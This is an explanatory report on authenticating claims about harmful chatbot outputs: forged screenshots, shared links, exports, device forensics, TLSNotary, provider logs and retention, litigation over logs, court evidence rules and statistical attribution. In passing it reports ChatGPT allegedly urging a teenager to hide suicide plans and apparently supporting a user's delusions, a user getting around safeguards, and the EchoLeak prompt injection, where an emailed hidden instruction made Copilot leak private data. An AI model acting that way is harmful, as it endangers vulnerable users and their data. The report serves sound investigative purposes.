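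Journalists confirmed some of these errors by running searches themselves. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* reports a search that returned a recommendation to eat one to three rocks per day, and GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* reports a result saying that dogs had played in the National Football League.

Other screenshots were fake. One appeared to show Google suggesting a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression, and the Times first reported it as a real result. The newspaper published a correction on May 24, citing a Google spokeswoman for the finding that the screenshot was fake. A reader's note on X, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), named the user who had made the image and said he had used Inspect Element. The note cited only the Times article and did not explain how its author knew this.

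The story continued to circulate after the correction. Three days later, Android Authority's *Google is playing whack-a-mole with disastrous AI Overviews gone viral* (2024) listed jumping off a bridge among the prominent viral suggestions. Quartz repeated the bridge answer as fact in an article that also covered Google's May 30 statement, in which the company denied it. Live Science's *Google's AI tells users to add glue to their pizza* included it with a warning that the outlet "could not independently verify the posts", and a January 2026 copy of the article still had no correction.

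In its statement, Google referred to "a very large number of faked screenshots" but gave no figure and reproduced none of the images. It listed fakes about dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. A week earlier, a Google spokeswoman had told the Times about examples "that were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". Some of the denials may therefore have rested on failed attempts to reproduce the outputs, which are much weaker evidence than Google's own records.

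Outsiders could do little to check. A later Times article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, reported that only one of six searches tested still brought up an Overview. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reported an estimate by the marketing firm BrightEdge that the share of searches with an Overview had fallen from 84 to 15 percent. Google disputed those figures, saying the firm had used an unrepresentative set of searches. Roytburg's colleagues at Fortune got no Overview when they searched for pizza, cheese and glue, but The Verge had recently got the glue advice again, now with a citation to a Business Insider article about the fiasco.

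Business Insider reported that some of the odder answers disappeared after people shared them. Willison wrote in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search* that he had heard AI providers talk internally about "screenshot attacks", meaning bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing picture. A company worried about such pictures will want to fix the answer quickly, perhaps before outsiders can confirm it.

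The faked bridge answer credited a Reddit user, so a skeptical reader could have searched for the post. Failing to find it would have been some evidence against the screenshot, but finding it would have proved little, because a forger can quote a real post. The reader would have learned more by finding a second person who had independently captured the same answer, or by asking whoever first posted the image for the original search.

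Google was probably right that the bridge answer was fake. It had a motive to deny a real one, but it had already admitted to the embarrassing answers about glue and rocks, and anyone with a good recording could have exposed a false denial. Google gave no evidence for its denials of the answers about dogs and smoking. The real errors also made the fakes more believable. Platformer observed that almost any screenshot seemed plausible once Google was recommending rocks.

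### Shared links and exported histories

A shared link is much harder to forge than a screenshot because the reader gets the text from the provider's own server. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account opens a snapshot of the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link. The reader should check that the address belongs to ChatGPT, since anyone can build a page that looks like a ChatGPT conversation.

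The snapshot in a shared link may be incomplete. A user can share a single response without the rest of the conversation, and later messages do not appear unless the user updates the link. By default, the link doesn't show whose conversation it was. The user can delete the link at any time, and deleting the conversation or the account also removes it. A recipient who continues the shared conversation gets a copy in their own account, which remains after the link is deleted. An assessor should probably make this copy immediately, and take screenshots as well.

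An export gives a more complete record. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the user receives a compressed folder with the conversations in JSON, a plain-text data format, and a viewer for reading them. The export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires 24 hours after the user receives it. Users of ChatGPT's business and healthcare workspaces can't request an export themselves. An export does not restore deleted chats, and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* adds that temporary chats never enter the history unless the user saves them. A conversation's absence from an export is therefore weak evidence that it never took place.

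Anyone can edit an exported file in a text editor. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for tamper-evident chat records, notes that users can do this without leaving a sign. An assessor can check for changes by watching the user request a new export and download it from OpenAI, then comparing it with the file the user first supplied. The export also lists the ID of each shared link and of the conversation it came from, so an assessor can use it to tie an anonymous link to an account.

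After receiving the file, the assessor should compute its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter. A matching hash later on shows that the file has not changed since the assessor received it, but not whether the user changed it before then.

### Traces on the user's device

Phones and computers keep records that their owners may not know about, but most of these show only that someone used a chatbot, not what it answered. *Advancing Web Browser Forensics* (2024) found that Firefox and Chrome store the addresses a person visited, the number of visits and the date of the last one. Most of the Firefox records could still be recovered after the user cleared the history. The host of TLP - The Digital Forensics Podcast says that browsers typically keep the times and identification numbers of AI chats rather than their full text. Such records can support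 or contradict a user's account of when a conversation happened.

AI apps sometimes leave the text of their output on the computer. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, had ChatGPT write an email on a test computer and then deleted the app. They found the text of the email in the computer's working memory before and after the deletion, but could do so only because nobody had restarted the machine. Traces of the app in the Windows registry, a database of settings, survived even a shutdown. The team also recorded the computer's connections to ChatGPT's servers, which an investigator can do only while the person is using the app.

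How much of a conversation can be recovered from a phone varies with the app and its version. An examiner at Dakota State University (2023) found ChatGPT conversations in files on an iPhone, but no trace of one that the examiner had deleted. Removing the app also removed the remaining conversations and left little more than the app's name. *Ex Machina* (2026), a study of AI companion apps on Android, recovered conversation logs in plain text.

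Device traces matter most when the model runs on the user's own computer, because no provider has a log. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) examined three popular programs for running models this way and recovered readable prompts and records of which models people had used. The same search could expose someone who had a local model write a harmful answer and then presented it as ChatGPT's, since the local program may have kept the original.

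The user usually controls the device, so harmful text in its memory may have come from a page that the user edited. Digital traces are more convincing when several agree, for instance when the browser history, the export and the shared link all show the same conversation number and matching times.

### Real words, missing context

An authentic record can still mislead if it omits part of the output. During the AI Overviews episode, people shared an answer that told users in bold type to clean a washing machine with "chlorine bleach and white vinegar", a mixture that can create poisonous chlorine gas. The New York Times reported that the answer also told them, in smaller type, to use one and then the other. Cropping the screenshot below the bold line would have removed that detail and made careless advice look like an instruction to mix the two.

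Chatbots offer more ways to do this than a search page. A user can ask for a story in which a reckless doctor gives advice, then share only the doctor's lines. Or the user can write instructions on ChatGPT's custom instructions page, which apply to every conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* confirms that people who open a shared link do not see these instructions. A link on OpenAI's website could therefore show an innocent question followed by a harmful answer that the user had requested in advance. The export does include custom instructions, so it is worth requesting even when the link is clearly genuine.

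A screenshot of a harmful answer doesn't show how many times the user regenerated the response to get it. If a harmful answer has a 2 percent chance of appearing on each attempt, a user who makes 100 attempts has an 87 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Screenshots from the first attempt and the hundredth are both genuine evidence that the system produced the answer, but the hundredth attempt is much more like elicitation and suggests a much lower risk to ordinary users.

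Users can also edit an earlier question, which starts a new branch of the conversation. Xing and colleagues say this makes it ambiguous which history is the "true" one. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, a community guide to the export format, reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT's exports store conversations in a branching structure. An assessor should therefore read the data file as well as the on-screen version, and look for questions with several answers. People may leave out context without acting in bad faith, since they naturally share the part that shocked them. Courts have a rule for incomplete excerpts, but a journalist or doctor has to ask for the rest of the conversation.

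Reporters who investigate long conversations ask for the full history. For *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times obtained the entire ChatGPT history of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter. Over three weeks, Brooks had become convinced that he and the chatbot had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He had written about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. The full history let the reporters trace how the belief grew and see what Brooks had typed before each extravagant answer. They also consulted outside experts and had two rival chatbots continue the conversation from partway through to test how other systems would respond to the same context.

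A complete history mainly protects against selective quotation. Its length also makes forgery less likely, because a forger would have to keep the dates, typing errors and references to earlier messages consistent across hundreds of pages. AI models can now write a million words cheaply, which weakens that protection, so it is still worth checking part of the history against the live account.

### Why a secure connection is no help afterwards

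People sometimes assume that the padlock in a browser's address bar can prove what a website sent. The padlock indicates TLS, the standard method of encrypting web traffic. When a browser connects, it and the server agree on a secret key $k$ that both of them hold. The server then sends each message $m$ with a tag

$$t=\mathrm{MAC}_k(m)$$

where MAC is a calculation that nobody can perform correctly without the key. If the tag is right, the user knows that the message came from the server and that nobody altered it on the way.

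The tag on a TLS message convinces the user that the provider sent it, because only the two of them have the key $k$ and the user did not write the message. It can't convince anyone else, because the user could have invented the message and used $k$ to compute a valid tag for it. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* concludes that a TLS session someone ran alone is exactly as convincing as a screenshot. A third party could verify the source if the provider signed each answer with a key that only it held, but TLS does not do this.

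### Bringing a witness into the session

TLSNotary is software that adds a witness to the connection. In its main mode it works as follows:

1. The user's computer and the witness's computer connect to the website together. They split the session key between them and jointly perform the calculations that a browser normally performs alone, so the user can't forge a message during the session.
2. The user asks a question, and the website sends its encrypted answer. The user can read it, but the witness can't.
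3. The software fixes cryptographic commitments to the exchange. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, hiding the text while preventing anyone from replacing it later.
4. The user chooses which parts to reveal. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without disclosing anything more, shows that those parts match the commitments.
5. If other people need convincing, the witness signs a statement that the session with that website was genuine. Anyone can check the signature afterwards. A witness who does this for others is called a notary.

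In a second mode, the witness relays the encrypted traffic between the user and the website.

The witness has to take part in the session because its share of the work stops the user from inventing messages. A user who ran the session alone had the whole key from the start, so no later calculation can distinguish the real transcript from an invented one.

An assessor can avoid having to trust anyone else by acting as the witness. Other people must trust the witness, because a dishonest one could help the user fabricate the whole session, and the mathematics can't rule this out. TLSNotary suggests requiring signed statements from several independent notaries and accepting the result only if enough of them agree. Under a three-out-of-five rule, a forger would have to corrupt three notaries.

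People rarely know in advance that a chatbot will give them dangerous advice, so the original exchange will almost never have a witness. But if the conversation is still in the account, the user could in principle reopen it with a witness present. That would show that the provider's server returned this text on the day of the check, and editing the page with Inspect Element would not affect the result. The user should reveal the whole conversation, because the feature that protects private details also lets them show one damaging answer and hide the message that asked for it.

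## Who holds the decisive records, and how do courts treat them?

A witness who joins a session weeks after the event can confirm only what the provider's server returns on the day they join. The provider may also have a log it stored when it produced the answer. A complete log can establish the origin of an output and most of its context. But the provider decides what goes into the log and how long to keep it, and the provider is usually the party accused in a dispute over harm.

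### What a log can contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs when an AI agent causes harm. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks such as shopping or writing software, but most of the list applies to chatbots too.

| Record | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| User's messages and system prompt | Who asked for the harmful content, and which hidden instructions applied |
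| Web pages, files and emails the system retrieved | Whether mistaken or planted text led to the answer |
| Answer, and any actions taken | The exact words, or what the agent did |
| Reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it answers | How the model reached the answer, although the trace can be misleading |
| Records from filters and other surrounding software | Whether a safeguard noticed the problem |
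| Time, session number, model version, temperature and random seed | Which deployed system answered, and how to replay the request |

The first row alone would have resolved much of the bromism case by showing whether the man mentioned food. Ezell and colleagues recommend a separate log for each component of the system. If a filter cuts a warning out of an answer, for instance, the warning will appear in the model's log but not on the user's screen.

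Investigating an agent requires further records because its harmful output may be an action. For example, the log of an online purchase should include the contents of the shopping cart before and after the agent used it. In 2025 researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues note that public advisories described the attack but not how Copilot had processed the email. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

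### What may be missing

Providers delete most logs eventually, and some very quickly. The companies change their terms often, so an assessor needs the version that applied on the day. These are the main consumer terms that three large providers had published by late 2025:

| Service | Saved chats | Deleted or temporary chats | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Kept until the user deletes them | Erased within 30 days | Legal or security reasons |
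| Claude (Anthropic) | Kept until the user deletes them | Erased within 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged for breaking the rules; up to 5 years if the user allows training on them |
| Gemini (Google) | Kept for 18 months unless the user changes the setting | Temporary chats kept for up to 72 hours | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen them |

Google keeps the chats its reviewers have seen for three years but separates them from the user's account, so they are of little use to someone trying to prove what Gemini told a particular person.

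Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider stores nothing by default. If a person used another company's app, that company may have the only surviving record of the conversation. If the model ran on the person's own computer, the provider never had a log.

Keeping flagged chats for longer helps only if the filters flag the right ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. That study covered many kinds of technical failure, so the figure may differ for harmful answers. But a filter could easily miss a calm, fluent and wrong answer about medicine, and the log would then be deleted on the ordinary schedule.

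### Who can get hold of a log

The account holder can usually export the conversation, but the export leaves out most of the technical records. People in the European Union can also demand a copy of their personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. The copy may include more than the export does, although the company can withhold material whose disclosure would infringe other people's rights. The company normally has a month to reply and can take two more months if the request is complex. The regulation does not cover the data of people who have died, so a bereaved family has to rely on national law or the company's goodwill.

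Someone who sues can demand the log through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. A judge can enforce the demand, but a lawsuit may begin long after a 30-day deletion period has ended. A lawyer should therefore start by sending the provider a letter telling it to preserve the conversation and giving the account name, the date and, if possible, the conversation ID.

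Regulators can demand records without suing. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children. Such orders tend to produce information about a company's practices rather than one person's transcript. Prosecutors do use individual conversations. Xing and colleagues cite *United States v. Rinderknecht*, in which an affidavit cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of his intent.

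The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that require AI logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the providers and the organizations using these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 21 lets authorities request them from the provider. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems like hiring tools.

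The law would not have helped the bromism patient, since a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone asks it about diet. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 requires a log of events relevant to risk and monitoring, but does not expressly require the full text of every answer. A compliant log might show when a system ran but not what it told the user.

### The New York Times and the accusation of elicitation

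The longest court fight over chatbot logs is about copyright. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained their models on millions of its articles without permission. It attached examples of a model reproducing long passages of its journalism.

Metz (2024), in *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'*, reported that OpenAI acknowledged a "rare bug" that produced exact quotes. But the company objected to how the Times had obtained them. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* accuses the newspaper of going to "elaborate lengths to intentionally manipulate prompts". In its February 2024 motion to dismiss, the company said that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts.

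How much the number of attempts matters depends on what the examples are supposed to prove. If a model reproduces several paragraphs of an article word for word, and the user did not supply them, its developer almost certainly trained it on a copy. Needing many attempts hardly weakens that conclusion, because no number of attempts would make an unseen article appear by chance. But the Times also argues that ChatGPT competes with it as a source of news. For that claim, it matters how often ordinary users receive Times articles, and examples that took thousands of attempts reveal very little about that. The logs of other people's conversations could show how often it happens.

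### Preserving the logs

The newspapers alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant part of the relevant logs since the day the Times sued. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. In May she wrote that OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so without an order (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). She therefore ordered it to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

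OpenAI (2025) objected the next day that the order made it disregard commitments to hundreds of millions of people and to businesses, schools and governments. The objection has force because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and anything a company stores can later leak or become evidence. At a hearing in June, District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is plausible, but most people who delete chats probably have more ordinary reasons.

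The order lasted about four and a half months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to save newly deleted data on September 26, 2025. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI may therefore still have a record of a harmful conversation that someone in the United States deleted in July 2025, but probably not of one deleted that October.

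### Producing 20 million conversations

The next dispute was over how many logs the newspapers could examine. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that they asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with personal details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Wang ordered the company to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

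The judges' reasoning is useful outside copyright cases. Wang found that three safeguards sufficiently protected users: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by court order who could use the material. She also held that conversations unrelated to the newspapers could be relevant to OpenAI's defense of fair use, a rule of US copyright law that permits some copying. Unrelated conversations are also needed for statistical reasons, because nobody can calculate how often something happens from only the cases in which it did. If the company chooses the search terms and runs the search, its opponent can't check what the search missed.

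OpenAI (2025) argued in November that the newspapers had conceded that only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might support their claim. At the same rate, 10 billion conversations would include 100,000 to 600,000 that might support it. OpenAI made this argument before it had produced the full sample, so the newspapers' count may have changed since.

The sample is also not a random selection of all ChatGPT conversations. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that it covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and those of large business customers. If one conversation in 10,000 reproduced an article, and users deleted half of those conversations but only a tenth of the rest, the rate among the surviving logs would be about one in 18,000. If Stein's inference about deletion is right, the sample understates how common copying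 was.

Changes to the system can also distort the count. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Later logs would provide little evidence of how the system behaved before the filter.

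The main question was still undecided in early November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that the parties were awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, in which a judge decides claims without a trial. Stein had dismissed some of the Times's claims in August.

### Can a provider be trusted with the evidence?

A company accused of harm has a reason to lose, withhold or misdescribe a damaging log. In a July 2026 motion, the Times and its fellow publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) accuse OpenAI of doing all three. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that some deletions continued after Wang's order. They also allege that OpenAI misled the court in May 2025 when it stated that it had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content.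 The publishers say that OpenAI's own witness contradicted this in April 2026, but the public copy of their motion omits much of the testimony, so outsiders can't judge how serious the contradiction is.

An OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the newspapers were invading the privacy of people with no connection to the case, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In August the company called the motion an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI in turn accuses the Times of deleting evidence that the newspaper used OpenAI's models.

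Wang had already found in March 2026 that OpenAI's designated witness was not properly prepared and that his answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, according to *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), a post on the AI-lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The finding suggests that an assessor shouldn't accept a provider's unsworn statement that it "found no such conversation" without asking how it searched, though it doesn't establish that OpenAI destroyed evidence.

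Altering a log is much riskier for a provider than declining to produce it. Engineers may have seen the original, backups may exist, and the user may have a screenshot or export showing the change. Logs also often help the provider by showing warnings that a complaint left out. A log that damages the company that produced it is especially strong evidence, since the company had no motive to invent it. A log that favors the company is worth comparing with a copy from the user's account or phone.

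### Keeping less and keeping the right things

The privacy argument against logging is strongest when it concerns everyone's conversations. Removing names does not fully protect privacy. Sidhu and colleagues point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. A chat about a rare disease in a small town may identify the writer even with the name removed. Heavier redaction makes the record less useful, and the News Plaintiffs complain that OpenAI's redactions left the 20 million logs "unusable".

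A person who reports harm, or their family, usually wants the company to keep the conversation. An anonymous sample of 20 million chats would be almost useless to them because they need one conversation tied to one account. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a short initial period, and extending it if an incident needs investigation or if the agent was doing something risky, such as helping with financial decisions. For chatbots, a button that let users preserve a conversation for a year would cover many cases with little effect on anyone else's privacy. It wouldn't help a user who died or who didn't recognize the harm within the initial period, so that period should probably be longer than 30 days for conversations about medicine or suicide.

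### Deaths, and the logs that families could not get

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had talked for months with characters on the app Character.AI. The app let users edit a character's replies, and the company's head of trust and safety told CBS News in 2024 that Setzer had rewritten some of them to make them sexually explicit. An authentic screenshot of such a conversation could therefore show the boy's words as the chatbot's. The company's edit history could settle who wrote them, but only if the other side could inspect it.

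Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because Character Technologies claimed they were trade secrets. The argument in court was mostly about other matters. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that at such an early stage and let most of the case proceed. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the conversations contributed to the death.

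The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August. They had found thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations after his death. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* quotes the chatbot encouraging him to keep his plans from his family, and alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If that is true, the records of those flags matter as much as the transcript, because they help show what the company could have known at the time.

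In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI argued that the parents had chosen excerpts that needed more context, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. It did not claim that the quoted words were fake. It said that ChatGPT had urged the boy to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that he had been at risk before he used it. The dispute at that stage was therefore over context and causation. A count of helpful messages settles neither, because their weight depends on whether they came at the moments of greatest danger and whether the chatbot undermined them in the next message.

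The person harmed may not be the user. Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, was killed in August 2025 by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then killed himself. Her estate did not own his ChatGPT account, so it could not simply request an export. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco that December, alleging that OpenAI had refused to provide the complete chat history. Soelberg had posted videos of himself scrolling through conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to support his delusions about his mother. The videos are good evidence that such conversations took place, but he chose what to show, and they do not establish what ChatGPT told him in the days before the killing.

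### A false statement that nobody believed

In the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, both sides agreed on what ChatGPT had written. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked it about a gun rights lawsuit. It replied that Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the lawsuit, was accused of embezzlement.

The context decided the case, and a screenshot of the embezzlement passage alone would have made the claim look far stronger than it was. When Riehl pasted in parts of the legal complaint, ChatGPT summarized them accurately. When he gave it a web link, it first responded that it couldn't open the link, then produced the false story. Riehl had seen warnings that the system could be wrong, had the real complaint, and soon established that the accusation was untrue. He never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court granted summary judgment to OpenAI, holding that a reasonable reader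 in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown the necessary fault, and that he could not recover damages.

### Getting a transcript before a jury

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party authenticating a record in US federal court needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims. A mother could testify that she found the conversation with the AI system on her son's phone, and point to details that only he would have known. The other side can still argue that the transcript is fake, and the jury decides how much to believe. A judge's decision to admit a transcript is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

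Since 2017, parties have also been able to authenticate electronic records with a written certificate instead of a witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that an electronic system produced the record and that the system gives accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which an expert normally verifies by comparing hashes. That comparison can't detect whether the user edited an exported chat before it was copied. A certificate from the provider covering its own log would be the most useful.

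The hearsay rule is less of an obstacle than people might expect, because it generally excludes out-of-court statements only when someone offers them to prove that their content is true. A family that offers ChatGPT's advice as evidence wants to prove that the chatbot gave it, and usually that it was wrong.

Under Rule 106, if one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require the introduction of any other part that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". A 2023 amendment made clear that a hearsay objection can't keep the missing part out. A provider could use the rule to answer a damaging screenshot with the prompts that led to it, and a family could use it to answer a provider's list of safety warnings with the messages that followed them. The rule doesn't require the whole chat history to be introduced, and it doesn't help if nobody kept the missing messages.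 State courts, where the Raine and Adams cases began, have their own versions of these rules.

### When the record is gone

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. It applies only if a party had a duty to keep the material because of a current or foreseeable lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and can't restore or replace it. A provider that deleted a chat on its normal schedule before anyone complained usually hasn't broken any rule.

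If the loss hurts the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. The harshest penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge may then tell the jury to presume the lost material was unfavorable, or decide the whole case against that party. The News Plaintiffs want the court to find that OpenAI's logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying, and to tell the jury that the company deleted billions of them. They rely on this rule and on others that punish violations of court orders.

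An assessor outside court can reason in the same way. If a provider erases every unflagged chat after 30 days, it would have erased this one whether the answer was harmful or harmless, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the missing log is no evidence either way. If the provider erased the chat after a complaint, the assessor might put the probability of that erasure at 20 percent for a damaging log and 2 percent for a harmless one, which would give a ratio of 10. The same reasoning applies to a user who deletes a conversation after the provider asks to see it.

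### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence and took public comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. It would apply when a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a human expert would have to meet the standard for expert testimony. The party would have to show that the conclusion rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied.

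Rule 707 would probably not cover a chatbot's harmful answer if a family offered it only to show what the user read. But it could well cover a program's conclusion that ChatGPT wrote a disputed transcript. The committee that drafted Rule 707 also drafted a separate rule for evidence that one side says AI has fabricated, but held it back in 2025. Under that draft, an opponent would first need enough evidence for a jury to find that AI had fabricated the item. The party relying on the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. Until courts adopt a similar rule, a well-made fake conversation has to meet only Rule 901's low standard to reach a jury.

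## Can the words themselves show which model produced them?

If a well-made fake conversation can reach a jury, assessors need a way to test the text itself. A language model generates words according to probabilities, so its answers have statistical features that a forger may fail to reproduce. The most precise tests need the model, the full context and the random seed. The provider may have all of these, but the person making the report does not.

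### How probable the model finds each word

The simplest test needs a trusted copy of the model. The assessor gives it the context that the person claims, followed by the reported answer, and records how probable the model finds each token. The assessor then estimates how probable the same tokens would be if a person had made the answer up. For an answer with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a claimed context $c$, the likelihood ratio is

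$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{model}}(x_t\mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{P_{\text{forger}}(x_t\mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

The assessor can multiply the token probabilities because each one already takes the earlier tokens into account. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) uses the same kind of product to express the probability a model assigns to a piece of computer code.

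Suppose an answer has 20 tokens. The model gives them an average probability of 0.5, and a human forger would have chosen them with an average probability of 0.2. The model is then 2.5 to the power of 20, or about 90 million, times likelier than the forger to produce this answer. Even an assessor who had thought forgery 1,000 times likelier than a true report should now favor the report by about 90,000 to 1.

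That result is much less solid than it looks. Nobody has a formula for how a forger writes, so the 0.2 is a guess, and the calculation raises any error in it to the 20th power. If the forger was good at imitating chatbot prose, or had a rival chatbot write the fake, the right figure might be 0.4, and the ratio would be only 87. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, argues that tests of this kind produce too many false positives for human text that happens to read like AI writing. Goedecke is discussing checking any text against every model a company has. An incident report names one system and one context, which makes the task easier, but a skilled imitator would still be a problem.

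*Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) notes that token probabilities also depend on things unrelated to who wrote the text, such as rare words, topic, style and length. Some tokens are almost useless as evidence because any writer would choose them. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, which will almost certainly continue with "Principia".

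The test can also reject a true report if the claimed context is incomplete. Suppose the genuine 20-token answer depended on a stored memory that the assessor doesn't know about. Without that memory, the model might give the same tokens an average probability of 0.15. The ratio would be 0.75 to the power of 20, which favors forgery by more than 300 to 1. Karvonen and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they compared five companies' versions of Llama 3.1 8B with their own copy. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older system prompt and message format, which probably explained much of the difference in their answers.

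Outsiders usually can't run the test on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the companies don't release the weights (the fitted numbers that make up a model). If a company has retired a model and deleted its weights, nobody can run the test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes how an outsider can estimate the probabilities by sampling while a model is still in service. The investigator submits the beginning of a text many times and counts how often the model continues with the token in question. At 100 tries per token, a 20-token answer takes 2,000 requests. The service must also let the investigator supply the beginning of the answer, which chat apps normally don't allow.

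A forger can defeat the test more easily by using the real model, for instance by having ChatGPT write a story about a reckless doctor and sharing only the doctor's lines. Because ChatGPT did write those words, comparing it with a human forger gives an enormous but irrelevant ratio. The assessor should instead compare the claimed conversation with other conversations the same model could have had. If the tokens have an average probability of 0.5 in the claimed conversation and 0.45 in the others, the ratio is about 8.

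Small edits are hard to detect too. Suppose a forger takes a genuine 20-token answer and replaces one word with one the model would choose only once in 1,000 times. If the other figures stay the same, the ratio is still about 180,000 to 1 in favor of the model, although the forger wrote the only word that matters. The assessor should look at each token's probability as well as the total.

### Replaying the random draws

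In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues published a more exact test, Token-DiFR, which makes use of the random seed. It checks whether the model would have drawn these particular words with this particular seed, and not merely whether it could have. It works as follows:

1. At each position, the model gives every possible token a score called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable token.
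2. The software uses the seed to generate a random number for each token from a bell-like distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. It multiplies each number by the temperature, adds the result to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. Over many seeds, each token wins as often as its probability requires.
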